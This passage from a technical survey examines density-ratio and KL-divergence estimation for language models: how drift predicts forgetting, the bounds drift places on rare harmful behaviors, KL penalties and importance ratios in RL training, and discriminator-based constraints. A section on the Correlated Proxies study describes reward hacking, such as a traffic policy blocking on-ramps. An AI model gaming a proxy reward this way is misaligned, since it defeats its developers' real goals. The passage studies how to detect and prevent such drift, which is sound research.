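Here $s$ is the classifier's log-odds that a human wrote the text, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from physics, where low energy means high probability, and $-s$ is the energy. With a perfect classifier, $Z$ would be 1 and $P$ would be the human distribution, as long as the language model could write everything a human might. Deng and colleagues estimated $Z$ because they could not assume that training had produced a perfect classifier.

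On human-written 40-token continuations of news articles, a classifier with the same architecture as the language model lowered perplexity from 17.57 to about 15.6. A larger classifier that started from a pretrained model and read text in both directions lowered it to about 14.0. Without a classifier, a language model with twice the original's parameters reached 15.74.

The gain in average log-probability on human text equals the Donsker–Varadhan lower bound on the KL divergence from human text to the model's text, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{human}}[s] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{LM}}[e^s]$. Over 40 tokens, the smaller classifier's gain of 0.12 nats per token adds up to 4.8 nats, and the larger classifier's gain adds up to 9.1 nats. Both classifiers compare the same two distributions, so the difference is entirely due to the classifier, and the true KL could be higher than either figure.

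The classifier's scores also contain far more information than its accuracy does. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), a longer companion paper, reports that a classifier like the smaller one was right 88.4 percent of the time on news, with continuations of 20 or 40 tokens. That accuracy guarantees only that the KL is at least 0.9 nats.

The conversion from perplexity relies on $Z$, which is hard to estimate because it is an average of ratios. Deng and colleagues calculated a low and a high estimate from 100,000 samples, and the two were nearly equal, though the researchers caution that both could still be biased. They could compute exact values for the last token of each continuation, though not for a whole response, by summing over all 50,096 possible tokens, and the estimates agreed closely with those values.

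Another check suggests that the learned ratio was still noticeably inaccurate. If the corrected model matched human writing, it would assign the same average log-probability to human text and its own text. The two averages differed by 21.64 for the original language model and by 6.20 after correction. The researchers sampled from the corrected model by drawing 10,000 continuations from the original model and choosing among them according to the classifier's odds, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

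The classifiers that Bakhtin and colleagues trained didn't transfer well to new material. One trained on fiction was right 91.7 percent of the time on fiction but only 59.1 percent of the time on Wikipedia, where one trained on Wikipedia was right 76.4 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues saw much better transfer with instruct models, perhaps because these models have distinctive habits. A classifier trained on UltraChat answers was right at least 89.9 percent of the time on answers to three other sets of prompts.

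### A comparison that seems to be missing

The obvious way to validate a learned density ratio is to estimate it from two language models' text and compare it with the exact log-ratio for the same responses. Two arXiv searches found no study that makes this comparison, though one may exist.

Published work has either density ratios estimated from text or exact ratios to check them against, but not both. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) computes the exact log-ratio between a model's and its deployed variant's probabilities for whole responses, and averages these log-ratios to estimate the KL divergence. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) uses an artificial language whose sentence probabilities are known, so the exact error in a language model's probability can be computed for every sentence.

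Most papers that learn the ratio work with a distribution whose probabilities cannot be computed. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) fits the ratio of real text to a mixture directly with a Bregman divergence, to avoid the poor calibration of classifiers. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) uses a classifier to compare example responses with those of the model in training. Neither paper has an exact ratio for real text to compare with the learned one.

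The Qwen pair would be a good place to start because both versions' parameters are public. Researchers could give both models the same prompts, sample from the full vocabulary, train a discriminator on the responses and plot its log-odds against the exact log-ratios. The average of the exact log-ratios would also show whether two models that a classifier tells apart 96.8 percent of the time are 3 nats or 300 nats apart.

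## Whether measured drift predicts changed behavior

Even when measured perfectly, KL divergence averages every change in a model's responses, while evaluators usually care about particular changes, such as a lost skill or a new willingness to do harm. In published experiments, KL ranks runs fairly well by how much the model forgets when the runs share a training method and a task. It is much less reliable across tasks and methods, and it can stay close to zero while a rare behavior becomes thousands of times as common.

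### KL and forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that they could predict this forgetting from forward KL on prompts from the new task, without testing the old tasks.

The clearest result came from a small image classifier that had first learned to recognize clothing and to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4, so many different sets of answers were equally good. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the classifier further on the digits alone, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on various correct labelings, and tested how well it still recognized clothing. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, a single quadratic curve relating KL to forgetting accounted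 for 96 percent of the variation (R² = 0.96). No measure of change in the classifier's weights or activations accounted for more than 58 percent.

They also tested whether lowering KL reduces forgetting. For each image, they found the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original classifier's predictions, then fine-tuned on labels sampled from it. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

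The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker for a language model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. R² was 0.71, and they attribute the weaker fit to noise in the KL and accuracy estimates.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*, with a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the average loss on other tasks. They trained two small models with three methods: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

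| | Shenfeld, images | Shenfeld, language | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small image classifier | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct versions |
| New task | Odd and even digits | Math, science or tool use | Instruction following, general knowledge or number puzzles |
| Runs | About 500 per method | Dozens, with varied training settings | 18, one per model, task and method |
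| Forgetting measured on | Clothing images | Six general benchmarks | The other tasks, plus math and two safety tests |
| Fit with forward KL | R² of 0.96 | R² of 0.71 | Correlation of 0.52 |

### Why the results differ

Squaring the correlation makes it comparable with the other two figures and gives an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit, so the gap is wider than it first appears. Both studies used forward KL on prompts from the new task, so neither the direction of the KL divergence nor the choice of prompts explains the gap.

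Much of the gap comes from pooling tasks. In the values Chen and colleagues published, the correlation between KL and forgetting within a single task is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. But supervised fine-tuning on the number puzzles produced KLs of about 800 to 1,250, compared with 3 to 61 on the other tasks, without a proportional increase in forgetting. One model lost nothing elsewhere after reinforcement learning on the puzzles, despite a KL of 71, while another lost 14 percentage points after fine-tuning on general knowledge with a KL of only 3.

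Response length may explain part of this, because a response's KL is the sum over its tokens. Taking the logarithm of KL shrinks the differences in scale but raises the overall correlation only to 0.62.

Even within a task, KL mainly separated reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. For every model and task, reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. Between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the run with higher KL forgot less in four of six comparisons. Noise may explain some of these reversals, since each comparison had one run per method and the KL estimates used only 100 examples.

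The image classifier is close to a best case for KL. It chooses among ten labels, so its KL can be computed exactly and doesn't depend on response length. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the training settings widely, which spreads out the KL values and makes a trend easier to see.

### Equal KL, unequal damage

A more direct test is to compare models with the same KL. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to translate between more than 100 languages. One of their methods adds a KL penalty to the training objective, and another trains only the bottom and top layers. They measured general ability by averaging scores on math, coding and reasoning benchmarks. The original model averaged 42.2.

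| Method | Forward KL | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong KL penalty | 0.05 | −3.4 |
| Medium KL penalty | 0.09 | −11.0 |
| Weak KL penalty | 0.23 | −23.6 |
| Bottom 4 and top 8 layers | 0.12 | +0.1 |
| Bottom 4 and top 12 layers | 0.13 | −1.0 |
| Bottom 4 and top 16 layers | 0.22 | −3.4 |

A higher KL went with a larger loss within each method, but KL was a poor predictor of loss across methods. At nearly the same KL, one model lost 3.4 points and the other lost 23.6. A loss of 3.4 points corresponded to a KL of 0.05 with one method and 0.22 with the other.

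Yuan and colleagues describe KL as a distance without a direction, so a model that phrases its answers differently can be as far from the reference as one that stops reasoning correctly. They also computed KL with the original model's output layer in place of each fine-tuned one, so the figures can miss changes in that layer.

Output distributions can also shift without a visible change in the tested behavior. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned three base models on examples of helpful or harmless answers. The models' next-token distributions shifted during training, but their refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 percent. Phi-3-mini, which already followed instructions, reached refusal rates of 8 to 40 percent with the same kind of training.

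Malhotra and colleagues tested for refusals with only 60 prompts, so a rate of 2 to 3 percent means one or two refusals. A single refusal in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent, so the test could have missed a modest increase.

### What a small KL guarantees

KL does provide one guarantee that holds for any model. Suppose a test gives each response a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fine-tuning changes the average score the most if every response that became more likely scores 1 and every other response scores 0. The change then equals the total variation, which Pinsker's inequality limits in turn:

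$$|\text{change in average score}| \le \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

The inequality holds for both forward and reverse KL, so an evaluator can use whichever is smaller. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, give a version with $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

With a KL of 0.02 nats, the average score can change by at most 10 percentage points. The limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it no longer excludes any change. The film-review model from earlier had a KL of 6.76 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a slightly tighter limit at large KL values, but for that model the limit is still 99.9 points.

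To guarantee a change of at most one percentage point, the KL for a whole response has to be below 0.0002 nats. In Hugging Face's test, rounding alone produced an apparent drift of about 5 nats over 500 tokens between models with identical parameters. An evaluator would therefore struggle to measure a KL small enough for a useful guarantee on long responses.

The bound is loose because KL counts every change in wording, while a score depends on only some changes. An evaluator could tighten it by using the KL between the distributions of final answers instead of full responses. But an evaluator who knows the probabilities of the final answers can calculate the change in score directly, without a bound.

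The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which the evaluator measured KL, so it can't account for the forgetting results, which used KL on new-task prompts to predict scores on other tasks. Khan and colleagues prove their bound for held-out test prompts, but their experiment measured KL on new-task prompts. It found that forgetting rose with KL across training methods, a pattern the theorem does not guarantee.

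### A rare behavior that becomes common

Suppose the reference model helps with a dangerous request once in a million responses, and the fine-tuned model does so once in a hundred. By the chain rule for KL, the total divergence splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL} = d(p\,\|\,q) + p\,K_{\text{harmful}} + (1-p)\,K_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $q$ is the old rate, $p$ is the new one, and $d(p\,\|\,q)$ is the KL between two yes-or-no outcomes with those rates. The other two terms measure how the responses changed within the harmful group and within the rest. Neither can be negative, so $d(p\,\|\,q)$ is the smallest reverse KL that this change can have:

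$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} = 0.0921 - 0.0099 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

A service that answers a million such requests a day would go from about one harmful response a day to 10,000. Yet the total variation between the two models can be as low as 0.01, so that the best possible classifier could tell which model wrote a single response only 50.5 percent of the time. Forward KL can be as low as 0.010 nats, which is smaller than reverse KL.

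Chi-squared, by contrast, is about 100, and it gives a bound suited to rare events. If the old rate is $q$, the new rate can differ from it by at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2\,q\,(1-q)}.$$

In this example, the bound is one percentage point, which is exactly the size of the change. But a sample of 100,000 reference responses has about a 90 percent chance of missing the behavior, and an estimate from a sample that misses it leaves out nearly all of the chi-squared divergence.

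KL can also give a useful limit on how common a rare behavior could become, if the evaluator knows its rate before fine-tuning. The table shows this limit for a total reverse KL of 0.082 nats.

| Old rate | Highest new rate | Highest new rate by Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 20% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 21% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |

Pinsker's inequality is accurate for a behavior that occurs half the time but greatly overstates how much a rare one can change. The improved limits still grow quickly with KL. The film-review model's 6.76 nats would be enough to raise a one-in-a-million behavior to more than half of all responses.

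If the evaluator knows which behavior to look for, counting it works much better than measuring divergence. A sample of 300 responses from the fine-tuned model has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one harmful response. A sample that size would be far too small to show that the rate before fine-tuning was one in a million.

### Using KL to choose where to measure

Counting takes a lot of compute when fine-tuning has made a behavior rarer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use KL to reduce the compute needed. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write comparisons of secret codes that always take the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 responses typically contains no failures, whether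 it comes from the original or the fine-tuned model.

Their method, ALE, has three steps.

1. Amplify the failure by reversing the effect of fine-tuning. For each token, ALE starts from the original model's log-probability, adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the original and fine-tuned log-probabilities, and rescales. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and positive values should make the failure more common.
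2. Locate a good value of $\alpha$. ALE samples responses at many values, 128 at each in the main example, and estimates their KL from the original model. It converts each KL into a rough failure rate, without anyone having to label a response. It then picks a value near the top of the range where the logarithm of that rate rises steadily.
3. Estimate the rate by labeling new responses at that value, 1,024 in the main tests. The failures and their token probabilities show how common the failure is there and how fast it changes with $\alpha$. ALE extends that trend back to the original and fine-tuned models.

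The conversion in step 2 uses the chain rule from the last example but ignores the two terms for changes within each group. If amplification made every response a failure and changed nothing else, the KL would level off at $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the original failure rate. A plateau of 11.5 nats would then mean a rate of 1 in 100,000. But if the mix of failing responses also changed by 2 nats, the plateau would be 13.5 nats, and the implied rate would be less than a seventh of the true rate. ALE therefore uses KL only for the shape of the curve and gets the rate from labeled responses.

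The estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. The largest errors were on longer pieces of code, where one estimate was five times too high and another about eight times too low. Importance weighting of the same responses was less accurate on some of these tasks. One of its estimates was nearly 80 times too low because the amplified model had not produced any of the failing programs found in the direct count.

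For six fine-tuned versions of the same model, tested on the same prompt, failure rates plotted against KL roughly followed a single curve over about four orders of magnitude. This is a favorable case for predicting behavior from KL, because amplification moves each model along a path chosen because it changes that particular failure. Ordinary fine-tuning could reach the same KL by changing something else.

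Reichherzer and colleagues warn that their KL-based rate "helps choose where to measure, but does not certify the extrapolation". They tested ALE only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short code. ALE also needs the full next-token distributions of both models, so an auditor with text-only access can't use it.

### Forward KL for lost abilities, reverse KL for new behavior

As the three-response examples showed, forward KL responds most to behavior that fine-tuning removes, and reverse KL to behavior that it adds. For example, suppose the reference model solved a problem 60 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model solves it once in 10,000 attempts. If nothing else changes, forward KL is 4.85 nats and reverse KL is 0.92. As the success rate approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL can't rise above $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92.

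If instead 1 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses show a behavior that the reference model never showed, reverse KL is infinite, but forward KL can be as low as 0.010 nats. An evaluator who reports only forward KL could easily overlook the new behavior.

The experimental evidence that forward KL predicts forgetting is weaker than the theoretical case. In an image experiment using a classifier with ten labels, Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.96 for forward KL, close to the 0.93 for reverse KL, and 0.80 for total variation. Their theoretical explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting also concerns reverse KL. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning reaches the always-correct model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model.

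Yuan and colleagues instead justify forward KL on the grounds that it measures every fine-tuned model from the same fixed reference. Reverse KL does this too, and the two are nearly equal for small changes, so this isn't a reason to prefer either direction.

Forward KL is practical for a developer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, because the developer can sample reference responses once and compute their probabilities under each new version. To detect lost abilities directly, the developer should use prompts that require those abilities. KL on new-task prompts is only indirect evidence of whether the model lost earlier abilities.

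## Training experiments that use ratios as a constraint

Developers also use density ratios during training to keep a model from moving too far from its reference. When the token probabilities are known, this constraint can work well if developers put the penalty in the right place in the training code. Learned ratios have worked as constraints in simulators, but there is little evidence yet that they work for language models. Training also tends to push a model toward responses whose ratio the estimator gets wrong.

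### The KL-penalized objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average reward minus a multiple of the reverse KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a response and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

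Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to responses A, B and C, and that C earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The best model writes C 45 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

No program can apply this formula to every possible response, so training takes many small steps along an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises the objective fastest.

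### Why an accurate KL estimate can give the wrong gradient

Changing a model's parameters changes its average KL estimate in two ways. It changes the estimate $K$ for each response, and it changes how often the model writes each response. The gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[K] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[\nabla K] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[K\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ft}}].$$

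Developers who subtract $K$ from the reward get only the second term, because the software treats rewards as fixed numbers. Adding $K$ to the loss instead gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation can't pass gradients through the random sampling.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works this out for k1, the plain log-ratio, and k3, Schulman's non-negative version. For k1, the first term of the gradient averages zero, so subtracting k1 from the reward gives the whole gradient, while adding it to the loss gives only noise. For k3, neither term averages zero, so using it only in the reward or only in the loss gives a biased gradient, even though both estimators give the right KL on average.

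The difference is easy to calculate for one-token responses. The table shows how strongly each penalty pulls one response back toward its reference probability, per unit of the response's log-odds. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training language models.

| Penalty | Response rose from 1% to 30% | Response fell from 30% to 1% | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct gradient) | 0.79 | 0.04 | Stable |
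| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.50 | −0.25 | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.29 | 0.29 | Stable |

The negative number suggests one reason for the collapse. A response whose probability has fallen from 30 to 1 percent has a k3 of 25.6. When k3 is in the reward, this acts as a large penalty on the response, so training makes it rarer still, which raises k3 further. The push away from the reference doesn't fade as the probability approaches zero. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.

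With k3 in the loss, the pull equals the difference between the two probabilities. This is the gradient of forward KL for the next token, averaged over prefixes that the fine-tuned model wrote. It still keeps the model near its reference, but by a different measure from the objective's. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses this version. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, as the table shows (0.50 + 0.29 = 0.79 and −0.25 + 0.29 = 0.04).

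### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition math problems, using four values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at some values of $\beta$ for Qwen and at three of the four for Llama. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every value.

They then compared the two stable versions on other tests. With $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's average scores were higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6 percent on two mathematics tests and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's relative gains were larger in mathematics (16 percent) than in the sciences (4 percent).

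Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bias. As the table shows, the same $\beta$ can pull the model toward the reference much more or less strongly with k3 in the loss. Performance fell as $\beta$ rose, and forward KL from the reference stayed lower with k3 in the loss. Some of the difference in performance may therefore come from a tighter constraint. Comparing the two versions at the same measured KL would help settle this. In a separate experiment on predicting what code does, training with no KL penalty worked best.

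Noise in an unbiased gradient also affects training. Amini and colleagues again trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, this time with reinforcement learning. They trained 18 models with a gradient based on k1 and 18 with the Rao–Blackwell version, which uses the exact KL at each position. The Rao–Blackwell gradient also accounts for how earlier tokens lead the model to positions where it differs from the reference.

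Rao–Blackwell runs produced 76 percent of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, and 95 percent of those with a KL below 5 nats. If the estimator made no difference, we would expect about half. Across five repeated runs with the same settings, rewards and KLs also varied much less with the Rao–Blackwell gradient. Both gradients are correct on average, so lower noise probably explains the advantage. Nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to much larger models.

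### Ratios for stale samples

Sampling responses is slow, so developers often use one batch for several updates. After the first update, the batch is stale because a slightly older copy of the model generated it. Importance weighting can correct for this with the ratio of the current model's probabilities to the older copy's. This ratio does not directly measure drift from the reference model.

Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio for token $t$ given the tokens before it. Developers can compute a weight for each token from these ratios in several ways. The table shows the results for a response whose three tokens have ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5.

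| Weight on token $t$ | Formula | Weight on the second token | Correct on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level (GRPO) | $\rho_t$ | 0.90 | No |
| Cumulative | $\rho_1 \cdots \rho_t$ | 1.08 | Yes, if later tokens don't affect the token's score |
| Sequence-level | $\rho_1 \cdots \rho_T$ | 1.62 | Yes |
| Length-normalized (GSPO) | $(\rho_1 \cdots \rho_T)^{1/T}$ | 1.17 | No |

The token-level weight ignores any difference in how often the current model and the older copy reach a given point in the text. The sequence-level weight corrects for this, but its variance can grow exponentially with length. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue for a compromise, the cumulative weight, which multiplies the ratios only up to the current token. The ratios of later tokens average 1 regardless of the earlier tokens, so leaving them out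 removes noise without adding bias. When the two copies are close, the sequence-level weight has about $T/t$ times the variance of the cumulative weight at token $t$ of a $T$-token sequence, so the reduction is largest for early tokens.

They combined the cumulative weight with a new form of clipping. Ordinary clipping drops a token from the update once its ratio has moved outside a fixed range in the direction the update would push it. With cumulative ratios, a fixed range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20 percent of late ones. Their range instead widens on a log scale with the square root of the token's position, matching the growth in the spread of the log-ratios. It runs from 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token and from 0.61 to 2.72 at the 400th, and it clipped 5 to 10 percent of tokens throughout.

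The team trained two models to solve competition problems with a Python interpreter. The results below are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token-level | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO, length-normalized | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| Cumulative, fixed clipping | not reported | 55.7% |
| Cumulative, widening clipping | 51.4% | 58.8% |

On the larger model, the cumulative weight with fixed clipping scored 0.2 points higher than GSPO, and replacing the fixed clipping range with a widening one added 3.1 points, so most of the gain seems to come from the clipping. The proof that the cumulative weight is unbiased also doesn't quite cover these runs. It assumes that a token's score depends only on the text up to that token, but the experiments gave every token the score of the finished response. That score also depends on the text the older copy generated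 after the token.

Clipping also determines which tokens a model learns from. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the variance of a token's ratio after a small update is roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 1 percent has about 98 times the variance of one with 90 percent. Rare tokens dominate the gradient when there are few updates per batch, but after many updates their ratios spread so widely that clipping removes them and common tokens dominate instead.

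This could explain why two earlier studies gave opposite advice. One made 16 updates per batch and recommended training mainly on tokens where the model was uncertain. The other made two updates per batch and recommended limiting the influence of improbable tokens, which are often the same tokens. A method that sets a separate clipping range for each group of tokens, based on the measured variance of their ratios, outperformed two strong baselines on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

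### Training without the ratio

If clipping is mainly what keeps training stable, the importance-ratio correction may be unnecessary. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested this by removing the correction and clipping from GRPO separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch. Training was almost unchanged without the correction but became unstable without clipping. Two GRPO variants also trained stably without the correction, and a third, Dr. GRPO, stayed stable for 300 steps even without clipping.

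Ratio clipping has no effect when developers make only one update per batch, because the current model is identical to the copy that wrote the responses and every ratio is exactly 1. In this setting, GRPO training improved at first, then collapsed, and the model moved far from the reference model. The reward fell to zero at around step 900, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

KL penalties can still be useful despite that failure. The team tried only one coefficient in this test, and it was a fiftieth of the smallest coefficient that Shah and colleagues used with fresh samples. A different algorithm without ratios or clipping did become stable with a strong enough penalty. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 stabilized training on very stale samples, as long as it was applied as k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Their runs on fresh samples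 worked without any penalty, possibly because they used a different algorithm and trained for fewer steps.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues replace the ratio with a simpler rule. They skip any response to which the current model gives an average log-probability above −0.15 per token, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 86 percent. They reason that changing an outcome's probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of at least about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$, which for the same $\delta$ is much larger when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. This method matched GRPO in ordinary training and remained stable with one update per batch. When they skipped the same share of responses at random, training collapsed within 100 steps.

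Neither the rule nor ratio clipping limits total drift. If each update can raise a response's log-ratio by 0.02 nats relative to the previous copy, 500 updates can raise it by 10 nats relative to the reference model. A developer who wants to limit total drift still has to compare the model with the reference model.

### A discriminator as the constraint

The experiments described so far used known probabilities. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents under a constraint estimated with a learned discriminator. They study reward hacking, in which training raises the reward that developers specified but lowers the true reward, meaning the one developers actually care about. They call the specified reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a reasonable base policy, and they say reward hacking has occurred when the trained policy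 earns less true reward than that base policy.

In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a policy trained only on average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, so the cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

For a policy that acts over many steps, knowing the probability of each action isn't enough. For example, a small change in insulin doses can lead to very different blood glucose levels later. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore constrain the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions over situations and actions. Nobody can compute these distributions directly in a complex simulator, so the method estimates their ratio.

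1. Run both policies and collect the situations and actions that each encounters.
2. Train a discriminator with the logistic loss to tell the two collections apart. Its log-odds $\hat d$ estimate the log-ratio.
3. Estimate chi-squared by averaging $e^{\hat d} - 1$ over the trained policy's own samples.
4. Subtract $\lambda e^{\hat d}/\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint.
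5. Update the policy on the adjusted reward, then repeat.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No constraint | KL from action probabilities | KL from discriminator | Chi-squared from discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
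| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every unconstrained policy hacked its reward. The discriminator helped most in glucose control, where limiting the action probabilities gave no improvement over the base policy. Chi-squared's advantage over KL is less consistent. When the discriminator received only the situations and not the actions, KL did better in the pandemic simulator, and chi-squared barely beat the base policy in traffic.

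These results show each method at the strength that gave the highest true reward. In practice, a developer can't see the true reward and so couldn't choose the strength this way, although chi-squared also performed well over a wider range of strengths.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model, but that experiment doesn't appear to test the discriminator. When a model writes one response to each prompt, both policies receive the same prompts, so the ratio over situations and actions reduces to the ordinary density ratio. They therefore tested only constraints on action probabilities, which are known for a language model. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The true reward was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 after training without a constraint, 16.81 with a KL constraint and 16.94 with a chi-squared constraint. The KL runs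 had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference between KL and chi-squared could be noise.

### Training against an estimator's mistakes

A learned ratio is harder to keep accurate when it is used as a penalty than when it is used only for measurement. Training reinforces responses that earn a high reward at a low estimated penalty, which pushes the model toward responses whose ratio the estimator puts too low. The error may be small on average when training starts but large on the responses the model later learns to write.

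A perfect discriminator becomes inaccurate as training changes the model, unless it is updated too. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward of 1 for C, suppose training has raised C from 10 to 30 percent. A perfect discriminator gives C a log-ratio of 1.10 nats, which makes the penalty 0.55. If the developer stops updating the discriminator, the penalty stays at 0.55 and C's net reward stays at 0.45, higher than that of A or B, so training pushes C toward 100 percent. At 100 percent, the true log-ratio is 2.30 nats and the true objective is −0.15, compared with 0.10 for the untrained model and 0.25 for the best one.

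Retraining the discriminator regularly, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, corrects this error, but other errors remain even with fresh data. If the penalty levels off at large KLs, as an ordinary classifier's estimates did in the Gaussian tests, further drift barely increases it. A developer could look for such errors by training a separate discriminator on new samples and comparing its estimate with exact log-ratios where both models' probabilities are available.

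### Learning the ratio of good responses to bad ones

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) introduces a method that uses the language model itself as the ratio estimator, so it needs no separate discriminator. The model is trained on responses that people have labeled good or bad, and the aim is to match the distribution of good responses, $p^+$. The probabilities under $p^+$ and under the distribution of bad responses, $p^-$, are both unknown.

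The method assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-,$$

where $t$ is the share of its responses that people would label good. Rearranging gives the ratio of bad to good:

$$\frac{p^-}{p^+} = \frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p^+} - t\right).$$

Higuchi and Suzuki replace $p^+$ on the right-hand side with the model being trained, then fit the resulting ratio to the labeled responses with the logistic loss. They add a KL penalty to limit forgetting. Unlike most preference methods, this one makes no assumption about how people choose between two responses. If the mixture assumption holds and the model is flexible enough, the trained model converges to $p^+$ as the data grow.

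The mixture assumption limits how much the ideal model can change. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at least $t\,p^+$, no response can become more than $1/t$ times as likely. If people approve of half the reference model's responses ($t = 0.5$), no response can more than double in probability, and the reverse KL from the reference is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Reaching the 6.76 nats of the earlier film-review model would require an approval rate below about 0.12 percent.

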